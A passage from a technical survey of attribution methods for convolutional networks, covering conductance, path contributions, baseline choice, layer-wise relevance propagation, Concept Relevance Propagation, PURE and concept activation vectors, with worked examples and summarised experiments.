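Dhamdhere's group proposed conductance instead. They start from integrated gradients and count only the part of the attribution that flows through a given hidden unit. Their formula contains a sum over all the pixels, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it reduces to

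$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

As the image fades in, the unit's activation changes a little at each step. Conductance multiplies each change by the gradient at that moment and adds up the products. With $n$ steps, this becomes

$$\text{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_k \left(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\right)$$

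For example, suppose $h$ rises from 0 to 2 and the output is the smaller of $h$ and 1. With five steps, $h$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first two and 0 for the rest. The sum is 0.8, and more steps bring it closer to the true value of 1.

If the gradient stays the same throughout, it can come out of the integral, which leaves the gradient times the total change in activation. Activation times gradient therefore equals conductance when the network is linear above the unit and the baseline gives the unit an activation of zero. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) derives this and also describes a second way to apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer, which moves the activations themselves in a straight line. Conductance moves the pixels in a straight line,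 so the activations usually follow a curve, and the upper layers receive only combinations of activations that an actual image, however faded, can produce.

The scores can differ a lot even in tiny networks. Each network in this table has one hidden unit $h$, and the examples follow those of Dhamdhere's group with some changes to the numbers:

| Hidden unit and output | Change in $x$ | Change in output | Activation × gradient | Internal influence | Conductance |
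|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 2x$, output $\min(h, 1)$ | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $h = x$, output $\text{ReLU}(h - 1)$ | 0 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| $h = -x$, output $h$ | 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Only conductance matches the change in output every time. Internal influence has the wrong sign in the last row because it omits the change in the unit's activation, which is negative there. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat this as a flaw. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, and that sensitivities need not add up to the output. They're right about sensitivity, but a graph meant to account for a response needs shares of that response, which conductance provides.

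Completeness also requires a layer that every signal passes through, such as the output of a whole block in a ResNet. The skip connection carries part of the signal past the convolutions inside the block, so the conductances of a convolution's filters can add up to much less than the change in the class score.

We can score an edge between two filters by replacing the class score $F$ with the upper filter's total response. The conductance of each lower filter is then its share of the change in that response.

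### Whether the integral is worth computing

Dhamdhere's group tested conductance on InceptionV1 with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they selected the ten highest-scoring filters, switched them off one at a time and measured how far the score of the predicted class dropped. The drops correlated at 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with activation alone. But the product of activation and gradient had the highest correlation, at 0.92.

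They argue that the test artificially favours activation times gradient, since removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. This is reasonable, but it also means that someone who only wants to predict the effect of removing one filter may not need the integral.

Removing several filters together is a harder test. Switching off an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, chosen by conductance, was enough to change the predicted class. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs. The researchers don't give a comparable figure for activation times gradient.

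They also trained simple classifiers on selected filters to distinguish five classes, and repeated this for four sets of classes. With five filters, average accuracy was 69 per cent for those chosen by conductance and 57 per cent for those chosen by activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the averages were 88 and 84 per cent. The test sets had only about 20 images per class, so this smaller gap may be due to chance.

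Shrikumar and colleagues tested a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that conductance had no advantage over the simple product of gradient and change in activation. They selected the 10 per cent of units whose activations had changed most, reset them to their values for a black image, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. The mean error was 458 for conductance and 457 for the simple product in the first convolutional layer, and 256 and 255 in the second. Conductance took 564 seconds to compute with ten steps, and the simple product took 14.

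Shrikumar's group warns against generalising from this, because the simple product remains vulnerable to saturation. DeepLIFT, an earlier method that replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes, reduced the error in the second layer to 146. However, both DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function but differ in internal structure.

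### Grouping filters by their contributions

Melander's group applied conductance to a much larger convolutional network, ResNet-50, and looked for filters that contribute together. They call the method contribution decomposition, or CODEC. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they measured how much every filter in a layer contributes to the score of the predicted class, summing the contributions over all positions to get one number per filter and image.

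CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions $c$ from a few recurring patterns:

$$\hat{c} = Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is a pattern that Melander's group calls a mode, and $z$ contains the weight of each mode for the image. Most of these weights are zero. The standard setting uses three times as many modes as filters. The modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out inhibition.

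At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than activations were. This supports the objection to Summit's choice of nodes, since a filter can respond strongly to an image without affecting its classification. In early layers, filters with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, but this relationship weakened with depth.

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by finding the ones most closely associated with a class and switching off the strongest filters in those modes. For the "black widow" class, removing 2 per cent of the filters greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected filters, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary filters more reliably than modes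 built from activations.

They also report that contribution modes match ImageNet classes more closely than activation modes do, especially in intermediate layers, although the autoencoder receives no class labels. The comparison somewhat favors contributions because each one depends on the gradient of the predicted class's score and so already carries information about the prediction, whereas an activation does not. The ablation results are better evidence. It would also be useful to compare the modes with a list of the filters that contribute most to each class on average, which needs no autoencoder.

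Some modes appeared to represent visual features that several classes share. For instance, two modes associated with violins picked out shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other things. But each mode belongs to a single layer, and CODEC doesn't show which earlier modes produce it. The modes could therefore serve as nodes in a graph, but CODEC doesn't provide the edges between them.

### From units to whole paths

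Conductance gives a unit's total effect on the output but not the paths that carry it. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues divided this total among individual paths in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). In a language model, they found that information about whether a subject is singular or plural travels to the verb mainly along one path. The method applies equally to convolutional networks.

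The derivation starts with the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to pixel $i_0$. By the chain rule, this gradient is a sum with one term for each path, and each term is the product of the derivatives along that path:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i_0}} = \sum_{i_1, \ldots, i_{L-1}} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial h^2_{i_2}}{\partial h^1_{i_1}}\,\frac{\partial h^1_{i_1}}{\partial x_{i_0}}$$

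Here $h^l_{i_l}$ is unit $i_l$ in layer $l$. Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and moving it outside the integral leaves one integral per path, which is the path's contribution:

$$C_{i_0, \ldots, i_{L-1}} = (x_{i_0} - x'_{i_0})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial h^1_{i_1}}{\partial x_{i_0}}\,d\alpha$$

Liu and colleagues use the same quantity and show how it connects the other scores. Because the derivation only splits a sum into its terms, adding the right terms back together recovers each of them:

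| Paths included in the sum | Result |
|---|---|
| All paths from one pixel | Integrated gradients for that pixel |
| All paths through one unit | Conductance of that unit |
| All paths through any unit of one filter | Contribution of that filter, as in CODEC |
| All paths through two linked units | Contribution of that edge |
| All paths | Total change in the output |

An edge in this table measures how much of the class score passes through both units, not the lower filter's share of the upper filter's response. A fur filter could supply most of a dog filter's response and still have a weak edge to it if the dog filter has little effect on the class score.

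### When paths cancel

A very small network shows what a pixel score can miss. It has one input and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

With $x = 1$, the hidden units have activations of 1 and 2, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The baseline $x = 0$ also gives an output of 0, so integrated gradients gives the input a score of 0. Along the first path, the derivatives are 1 and 2, so its contribution is 1 × 2 = 2. Along the second, they are 2 and −1, so its contribution is −2. The two contributions cancel, but setting either hidden unit to 0 would change the output by 2.

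Here we can already see the cancellation in the conductances of the two hidden units, +2 and −2. But suppose we insert another unit, $u = \text{ReLU}(x)$, between the input and the two hidden units. The conductance of $u$ is +2 − 2 = 0, so a graph whose nodes are selected by conductance would leave it out, even though all the signal passes through it.

Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in a fully connected network, not a convolutional one, trained on MNIST with three hidden layers of 128 units each. They picked a "silent" unit in the first hidden layer, one that was often active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. Many of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from this unit to that score made sizeable contributions, but the positive and negative ones almost cancelled out.

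The group chose this unit because it was silent, so they also checked the other units. They compared the gross contribution, which ignores signs, with the net contribution. The ratio of gross to net was roughly three times as high when they divided a unit's contribution into paths as when they divided it only into edges to the next layer. They found the same in three networks with different random starting weights.

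Part of this increase is inevitable, because finer divisions can reveal more cancellation but never less. For example, an edge with a contribution of +2 may consist of two paths that contribute +3 and −1. The main finding is therefore the size of the increase. Untrained networks would make a useful comparison, because random positive and negative weights should also produce a lot of cancellation.

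To check the path contributions, Liu's group replaced the signal along selected paths with its baseline value and measured the change in output. The contributions predicted the average change well for the 100 strongest paths of the silent unit. They also predicted the effect of replacing all the positive paths or all the negative ones together.

However, a path's contribution isn't always the effect of removing it, because paths can interact. Liu's group gives the example $y = a + b - ab$, where the product comes from a hidden unit that receives both inputs. With $a = b = 1$, the output is 1. Removing either input's path to the product raises the output to 2, and so does removing both. Path contribution assigns each path −0.5, the average of its effect with the other path present (−1) and absent (0). This keeps the total correct, but removing either path would not change the output by 0.5.

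### Searching for the strongest paths

The number of paths multiplies with every layer. In VGG-16, choosing one filter from each of the thirteen convolutional layers gives about $2 \times 10^{31}$ paths, which is too many to list or draw, even before counting positions within the feature maps.

The strongest path is fairly easy to find for a single image and a single gradient, because each path's contribution is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so standard algorithms for finding the longest route through a graph can be used. This no longer works when gradients are integrated, because each contribution becomes a sum of products, one for each step between the baseline and the image.

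Liu and colleagues get around this with a best-first search, which builds paths one unit at a time from the input. For each partial path, the search calculates an upper bound on the contribution of any complete path that begins that way:

$$|C_p| \le \sum_t |v_t|\,R_i(t)$$

At integration step $t$, $v_t$ is the product along the partial path, including the change in the pixel and the weight of the step. $R_i(t)$ is the largest absolute product of any continuation from the current unit $i$. One backward sweep through the network computes $R_i(t)$ for every unit, since the best continuation from a unit consists of one link and the best continuation from the next unit.

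The search keeps partial paths in a queue and extends the one with the highest bound first. Suppose the queue holds two, with bounds of 6 and 5. The search extends the first and finds complete paths with contributions of 4 and 1. The second could still lead to a contribution above 4, so the search extends it too and finds a path with a contribution of 4.5. It can now return the path with 4.5 as the strongest and the path with 4 as the second strongest, as long as no other path that extends the second partial path has a higher bound. It never examines partial paths whose bounds are too low.

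In a fully connected network with twelve hidden layers, this search found the strongest 100,000 of about $10^{28}$ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. It is not guaranteed to stay this fast, because loose bounds would force it to explore many more branches. It also used up to 80 gigabytes of memory. Whole filters are harder than single units because each filter covers many positions with different gradients, so a tight bound is difficult to calculate. Ranking all the filter paths in a network like VGG-16 is therefore still impractical with this search.

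Even a perfect search may return too many paths to read. In the MNIST network with three hidden layers, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1 per cent of the edges between two layers and nearly 10 per cent of the units in a layer. Liu's group concludes that the computation is sparser across paths. But 0.1 per cent of the network's 1.6 billion paths is still 1.6 million paths, while 10 per cent of a layer is about 13 units.

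A more practical approach is to fix a few nodes and add up all the paths that pass through them. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this for a language model. The search starts with an input word and the output, then adds the most influential node from each layer in turn. It is fast, but it selects nodes by their net influence, so it would probably skip a node if the influences of its paths cancel. When Liu's group tried a similar layer-by-layer search on the MNIST network, the search had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted before it found all the strongest ones.

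### Paths in a convolutional model of the retina

Liu and colleagues measured path contributions in only one convolutional network, a small model of a mouse retina. It takes 30 frames of film and predicts the firing rates of 36 recorded retinal cells. It has two convolutional layers with 16 filters each and an output layer, so only 16 × 16 = 256 filter paths lead to each cell. Each path's contribution includes all positions in the feature maps.

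For one cell, at a moment when it fired strongly, the group compared these paths with the cell's instantaneous receptive field. This is the gradient of the cell's response with respect to the film, which shows which changes in light would make the cell fire more or less. Just three of the 256 paths added up to a pattern that correlated at 0.95 with the full receptive field.

The 0.95 figure describes how well three paths reproduce the model's own receptive field, not how well the model matches the retina. The model's predictions for this cell had a correlation of 0.57 with the recorded firing rate. The result covers only one cell at one moment, so three paths may not be enough at other times.

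Across all 36 cells, four combinations of paths accounted for a median of 82 per cent of the variation in path contributions over time. The gross contribution was typically 6.2 times the net one, so strong excitation and inhibition cancelled out here too. In the cell examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer filters as the strongest excitatory ones, which the scores of single filters could not have shown. A second model with different random starting weights gave similar results for that cell.

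This is good evidence that path contributions can explain a shallow convolutional network in detail, but much weaker evidence that they can do the same for ResNet-50, which has far more layers and filters. Liu's group also studied a vision transformer, but only by following paths through two of its blocks at a time and adding up everything in between.

### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients, conductance and path contribution all explain a change from a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to the pupil of an eye. Similarly, a filter that responds as strongly to the baseline as to the image may appear to contribute nothing.

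*FRInGe* (2026) describes each baseline as a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing. A black image removes all light, while a blurred copy of the photograph removes detail but keeps the colours. The choice of baseline strongly affects pixel scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on ResNet-18 with a measure that is higher when the top-ranked pixels matter more to the prediction. The method scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred image.

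Path contributions were more stable in the tests by Liu's group. For the silent MNIST unit, black, grey, white and average baselines all gave similar patterns of cancellation, and generally shared more than 80 per cent of their strongest paths. On a few images, though, almost every path changed sign between two of the baselines. The unit's activation on these images lay between its activations on the two baselines, so it rose from one and fell from the other. In a graph, changing only the baseline would make all the excitatory edges through that unit inhibitory.

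One remedy, Expected Gradients, averages the scores over many baselines, usually images from the dataset. This makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but it takes more computation and may average away sign changes of this kind.

Tests of these scores also depend on a baseline, because removing something means replacing it with something else. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this for a linear model and a test that deletes the most important pixels first. Integrated gradients and input times gradient perform best when the test replaces pixels with zeros, while the plain gradient performs best when it replaces them with random noise. The same could be true of hidden filters, so if a score with a zero baseline does well in an experiment that sets filters to zero, this may be partly because both use zero.

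## Relevance propagation through a chosen filter

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs no baseline. LRP starts with the class score for one image and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until every pixel has a share. A unit's share is called its relevance. Most users wanted only the final heat map and ignored the relevance of the hidden units, which a cross-layer graph needs.

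### Sharing a unit's relevance among its inputs

Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$. Each lower unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$, its activation times its weight, to the sum $z_j$. In the basic rule, a lower unit's share of the relevance matches its share of the sum:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contribute 4, 3 and −2. The contributions sum to 5, so the inputs receive relevances of 8, 6 and −4. The third is negative because that input reduces the unit's activation. If the unit's relevance were −10, the third input would receive +4, because it reduces the activation of a unit that counts against the class.

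The three shares add up to 10 again. This property, called conservation, keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. Conservation is exact only without biases. With a bias of 1 in the example, the sum including the bias would be 6, and the inputs would together receive only five sixths of the relevance.

Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the relevance among the inputs. Bach's group points out that dividing it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would also conserve it, but every input's relevance would then have the same sign. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

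The basic rule also becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If the third input contributed −6.9 instead of −2, the sum would be 0.1 and the shares would be 400, 300 and −690. They still add up to 10, but a graph would show three enormous edges into a unit that barely responded. Several variants of the rule reduce this problem:

| Rule | Change to the basic rule | Shares for contributions of 4, 3 and −2 | Total |
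|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 8, 6, −4 | 10 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | Moves the sum away from zero by ε | 6.7, 5, −3.3 | 8.3 |
| Gamma, with γ = 0.25 | Multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ | 7.4, 5.6, −3.0 | 10 |
| Positive-only | Ignores negative contributions | 5.7, 4.3, 0 | 10 |

The epsilon rule makes the shares more stable but does not fully conserve relevance. In the unstable case, it would reduce the shares to about 36, 27 and −63, which add up to only 0.9 before rounding. The gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, as *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes. Many researchers use different rules in different parts of the network, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, these combinations reflect the model's behaviour better than any single rule. Some rules can still assign relevance to an input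 that has no effect on the output.

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as activation times gradient, so it has the same problem with saturation. Only the variants of LRP give scores that differ from the gradient scores.

### Following the relevance of one filter

Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in a 2022 preprint and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. At a chosen layer, CRP sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero, then continues the backward pass. This gives a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the class score through that filter. The backward pass can also start from the filter's own activation, which shows what made the filter respond, whether or not the class score depended on that filter.

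Adding up a filter's relevance over all positions gives a score for the whole filter, which can rank filters differently than a heat map suggests. In a photograph of a dog, a "fur" filter had more total relevance than an "eye" filter, but the eye stood out in the ordinary heat map because the eye filter's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels.

To score an edge, Achtibat's group adds up the relevance that passes from upper filter $j$ to lower filter $i$, over all positions $s$ of the upper feature map and $r$ of the lower one:

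$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{s} \frac{R_j(s)}{z_j(s)} \sum_{r} z_{ij}(r, s)$$

The lower filters with the highest scores become the next nodes in the graph. Repeating the step for each of them extends the graph downwards, with a separate backward pass for every node. Suppose a lizard filter draws on a "head" filter and a "scales" filter, which pass relevance of 5 and 3 to the same "stripes" filter further down. A single pass from the lizard filter would give the "stripes" filter a relevance of 8, without showing how much came through "head" and how much through "scales". Masking all but the "head" filter recovers the 5. With three lower filters per node, a graph that extends three layers down needs 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 passes if every branch stays separate.

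Achtibat's group built such a graph for a photograph of a lizard (a green anole), using a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales responses between layers. In the last convolutional layer, a filter for lizard legs and heads drew on lower-layer filters for heads, eyes, scales, legs and tube-like shapes. Heat maps for the separate paths through the graph showed that some of these lower-layer filters had picked out the head and others the legs.

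Another graph shows why a filter's label isn't enough to explain its response. For a leopard, the most relevant inputs to a filter the group had labelled "animal in dry grassland" were filters for trees, leaves, grass and straw-like textures. A filter for spots also received some relevance.

These edges describe one image and one class, and their signs can reverse for another class. In the last convolutional layer of the same version of VGG-16, four filters responded to buttons in similar places. For the "remote control" class, the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost the opposite. Merging these filters into one "button" node because they respond together would hide how the network distinguishes the two classes.

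### Choosing example images by relevance

A graph of numbered filters is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the filters detect. To find out, researchers usually look at the images that activate a filter most strongly. Achtibat's group instead selects the images in which the filter has the most relevance, and calls this relevance maximisation.

The two methods can choose different images because a strong response may have no effect on later layers. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU($a - b$), where $a$ and $b$ are the responses of two filters. An image with $a = 10$ and $b = 12$ activates the first filter strongly, but the later unit outputs 0 and passes no relevance back. For an image with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the unit outputs 3 and the first filter receives relevance. The first image therefore ranks higher by activation, and the second ranks higher by relevance.

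The images that most activated filter 350 in VGG-16's twelfth convolutional layer showed brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse texture. The classes for which it was most relevant were alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the alligator photograph where its relevance was highest, it ranked second in the layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total relevance, but in the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8 per cent.

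Relevance maximisation also depends less than activation maximisation on whether researchers rank images by a feature map's sum or by its largest value. For filter 323 in the last layer, ranking by summed relevance, largest relevance or summed activation produced maritime scenes, while ranking by largest activation mostly picked out the legs of long-haired dogs.

Relevance shows only what the network uses a filter for, and the filter may respond to much else. Achtibat's group suggests looking at both sets of images, which seems sensible, especially since any errors in the propagation rule carry over to the relevance ranking.

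### Watermarks, filter removal and a user study

CRP helped find spurious features. In one ImageNet photograph of a safe, the heat map highlighted a watermark across the middle. Achtibat's group added up each filter's relevance within that region and found six especially relevant filters in the tenth convolutional layer, including filter 361. The images that activated these filters most suggested that they detected thin white strokes, but the images in which they were most relevant mainly showed written characters.

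The group then zeroed the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The network could still recognise the safe without them. Relevance had correctly identified the watermark as a feature that helped the classification, but the network did not need it for this image.

The group also searched in the other direction, from filter 361 to the classes that relied on it, and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The filter also detected useful features, such as a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it would remove this evidence along with the watermark, so the group suggests correcting only the affected classes.

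To test the filter scores more generally, they ranked the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by relevance for each of 250 images, then set them to zero in order. Removing the 20 most relevant filters reduced the network's confidence by 95 per cent on average. When they started with the least relevant, the network remained confident until only a handful of filters were left. These results are good evidence that the ranking finds filters that matter to the class score, but they don't test the edges, because the group ranked filters within a layer and didn't check which lower filters drove them.

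There are still many filters to inspect. On average, the top 100 filters accounted for 95 per cent of the relevance in favour of the prediction, but a typical graph shows only two or three per node. Some of the filters shown are also hard to interpret. For a photograph of a koala, the most relevant filters mostly highlighted the face, but the group couldn't tell what several of them detected.

Achtibat's group also ran a user study with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The group retrained two VGG-16 networks on images with thick black borders. For one network, the border appeared only with certain classes, so the network learned to use it, and cropping it out lowered the class score by an average of 31 per cent. For the other, the border appeared with every class, and cropping it out changed the score by 0.3 per cent. Each participant saw 14 explanations from one method and judged whether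 the border had affected each prediction.

| Method | Accuracy | Participants' confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP heat map | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so CRP's advantage is substantial. The participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did little better than chance, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by how convincing people find them. Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in 27 per cent of the cases where it had no effect.

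The CRP explanations, however, showed four filters, each with its own heat map, example images and a short written label. A captioning system suggested the labels, and the researchers refined some of them. The study therefore supports the explanations as a whole, and it's unclear how much of the improvement came from CRP's scores and how much from the labels. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, and they didn't see any links between layers.

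### Splitting a filter by what drives it

A CRP graph normally has one node per filter, so the example images for a polysemantic filter will mix its meanings, although the edges may be clear within a single image. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits such a filter according to the lower-layer filters that make it respond. An explanatory graph splits filters by the position of their peaks, so it can fail to separate two meanings that occur in the same place.

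PURE starts with the 100 images that activate a filter most. For each image, it lists how much every filter in the layer below contributed to the response, then groups similar lists using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each cluster becomes a separate node, which Dreyer and colleagues call a virtual neuron.

Suppose a filter responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, and only two lower filters matter, one for fur and one for parallel lines. The dog images might have contributions of (9, 1) and (8, 2), and the maze images (1, 8) and (2, 9). The algorithm would find two groups, with averages of (8.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 8.5). A new image with contributions of (7, 3) is closer to the first average, so PURE would assign it to the dog node.

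PURE follows the LRP framework to score edges, but by default it calculates each score as activation times gradient. Hesse's group used a similar score to test for polysemantic filters, but PURE needs no class labels and can separate two meanings within one class.

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the filters in the penultimate layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They cropped each image to the part that activated the filter, then used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. A good split should put similar crops in the same group and dissimilar crops in different groups.

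PURE separated the crops better than an earlier method that clusters the activations of the filter's whole layer. This held for all three networks and for splits into two to five groups. PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a large image network that the researchers treated as an ideal but computationally demanding comparison.

Activations did worse because they describe everything in the image. For example, one ResNet filter responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats. These objects change the activations of other filters in the layer, which makes the images look less alike. PURE counts only what contributed to the chosen filter, so the aeroplanes and boats matter much less.

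Dreyer's group acknowledges that CLIP is an imperfect reference. Filter 271 in ResNet-50 seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the filter may be responding to the same feature in both. PURE also makes mistakes, such as grouping images from one class together because their contributions are almost identical.

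PURE also splits every filter into a number of nodes that the researchers choose, whether or not the filter needs splitting. In ResNet-50, only a few hundred of the 2,048 filters showed a large improvement when divided in two, and some appeared to have three meanings. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index that could identify the most promising filters to split before anyone runs PURE. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, PURE can't reassemble a feature that the network has spread over several filters.

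### How much the scores depend on the rule

The most serious objection to LRP concerns the positive-only rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that its heat maps can lose almost all information about the later layers. Suppose each layer has two filters, A and B, and the rule always passes 60 per cent of A's relevance to the lower A and 40 per cent to the lower B. It divides B's relevance 30 to 70. The table shows how much ends up in A, depending on where all the relevance began:

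| Layers passed | Share in A if it began in A | Share in A if it began in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 48% | 39% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 41.7% |

After three layers, the starting point hardly matters. Every share is positive, so each step averages away some of the difference between the two starting points. The basic rule doesn't have this problem because negative shares can preserve the difference.

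Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. With the positive-only rule, VGG-16 produced almost identical heat maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a photograph containing both animals. Randomising the last layer also left the maps nearly unchanged, except that their sign sometimes flipped. The common setting that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones had the same weakness.

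*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) later defended these rules in part. It argues that filtering out negative relevance aligns the scores with the input, so a map can reliably mark regions that affect the output when covered, even though it is insensitive to randomised parameters. This is a reasonable defence of a heat map but a weaker one of a graph, whose edges are supposed to explain a particular filter or class.

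CRP graphs are less vulnerable than these heat maps in one respect. An edge between neighbouring layers involves only one sharing step, and in the small example a single step still leaves a clear difference between A and B. The relevance of the button filters also had different signs for remote controls and laptops, so it depended on the class. The danger grows when relevance is traced down through many layers with a positive-only rule.

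Milder rules still require a choice of settings. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tried five values of γ between 0 and 0.25 in the convolutional layers and found LRP's performance "highly sensitive" to the choice. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that users have to adjust such settings for each dataset. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the adjustment with an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and refines the best. But the search optimizes heat maps, and a setting that improves a heat map may not give the right scores for edges between filters. Drawing the same CRP graph under several rules and checking which edges remain would be more informative.

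### Links between pairs and whole circuits

Dreyer et al. describe PURE as identifying circuits, but their experiments use only the contributions from the layer immediately below. Although CRP reaches further down, it also scores edges one pair of filters at a time, and strong pairwise links don't show how the filters work together.

For example, if inputs $a$ and $b$ are each either 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU($a + b - 1.5$) activates only when both are 1, while one that computes ReLU($0.25a + 0.25b$) activates when either is 1. When both inputs are 1, both units output 0.5, and in each case the two lower filters have equal edges. If $a$ stands for feathers and $b$ for a branch, the graph can't show whether the upper filter requires both or would respond to either alone.

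Masking filters in several layers at once with CRP partly addresses this objection, because it isolates the relevance that passes through a whole chain of filters. This shows more than separate links do, but it still traces only the route and doesn't show what happens when part of the chain is missing. Dreyer's group suggests clustering the contributions from full circuits as future work.

Several later systems use CRP on one layer at a time, so the question doesn't arise. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) extracts features from the last convolutional layer with CRP and looks for relations among them. *LLEXICORP* generates written explanations from the most relevant filters of a single layer, together with their heat maps and example images. CRP has also been used on data other than photographs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical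 testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network for genetic sequences and traces which bases contribute, through a given filter, to the score for a cell type.

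## Graphs whose nodes are directions in activation space

PURE can't represent a feature spread over several filters. A graph that represents such a feature needs nodes that each cover many filters. The usual choice is a concept vector, which gives every filter in a layer a weight.

Suppose a layer has two filters, and the vector for "striped" gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. To measure how strongly the concept is present at a position, we multiply each filter's response there by its weight and add the products. Responses of 4 and 3 at one position give 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, while responses of 5 and 0 at another give 4. Ranking the positions by the first filter alone would put the second position higher, although the concept is more strongly present at the first.

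A set of weights, one per filter, defines a direction in a layer's activation space. A single filter is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer has a fixed number of filters but infinitely many directions, so the difficulty is finding the ones the network uses.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) finds a direction from examples of a concept. For stripes, a researcher collects striped images and random images, then records a layer's activations for both. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

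TCAV then measures how the score of a class changes with a small step in that direction. DEEL-AI, which maintains a software library for such methods, gives the formula as

$$S_c(x) = v \cdot \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial f_l(x)}$$

where $f_l(x)$ contains the layer's activations for image $x$, and $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S_c$ is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score in 45 of 50 photographs of zebras, the TCAV score is 0.9.

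The classifier may learn something other than the intended concept. A classifier for cars could separate its examples by detecting roads, and its vector would then at least partly represent roads. *Probing the Probes* (2025) demonstrates this kind of misalignment in ResNet-50, using 148 labelled objects such as buildings, dogs and cars.

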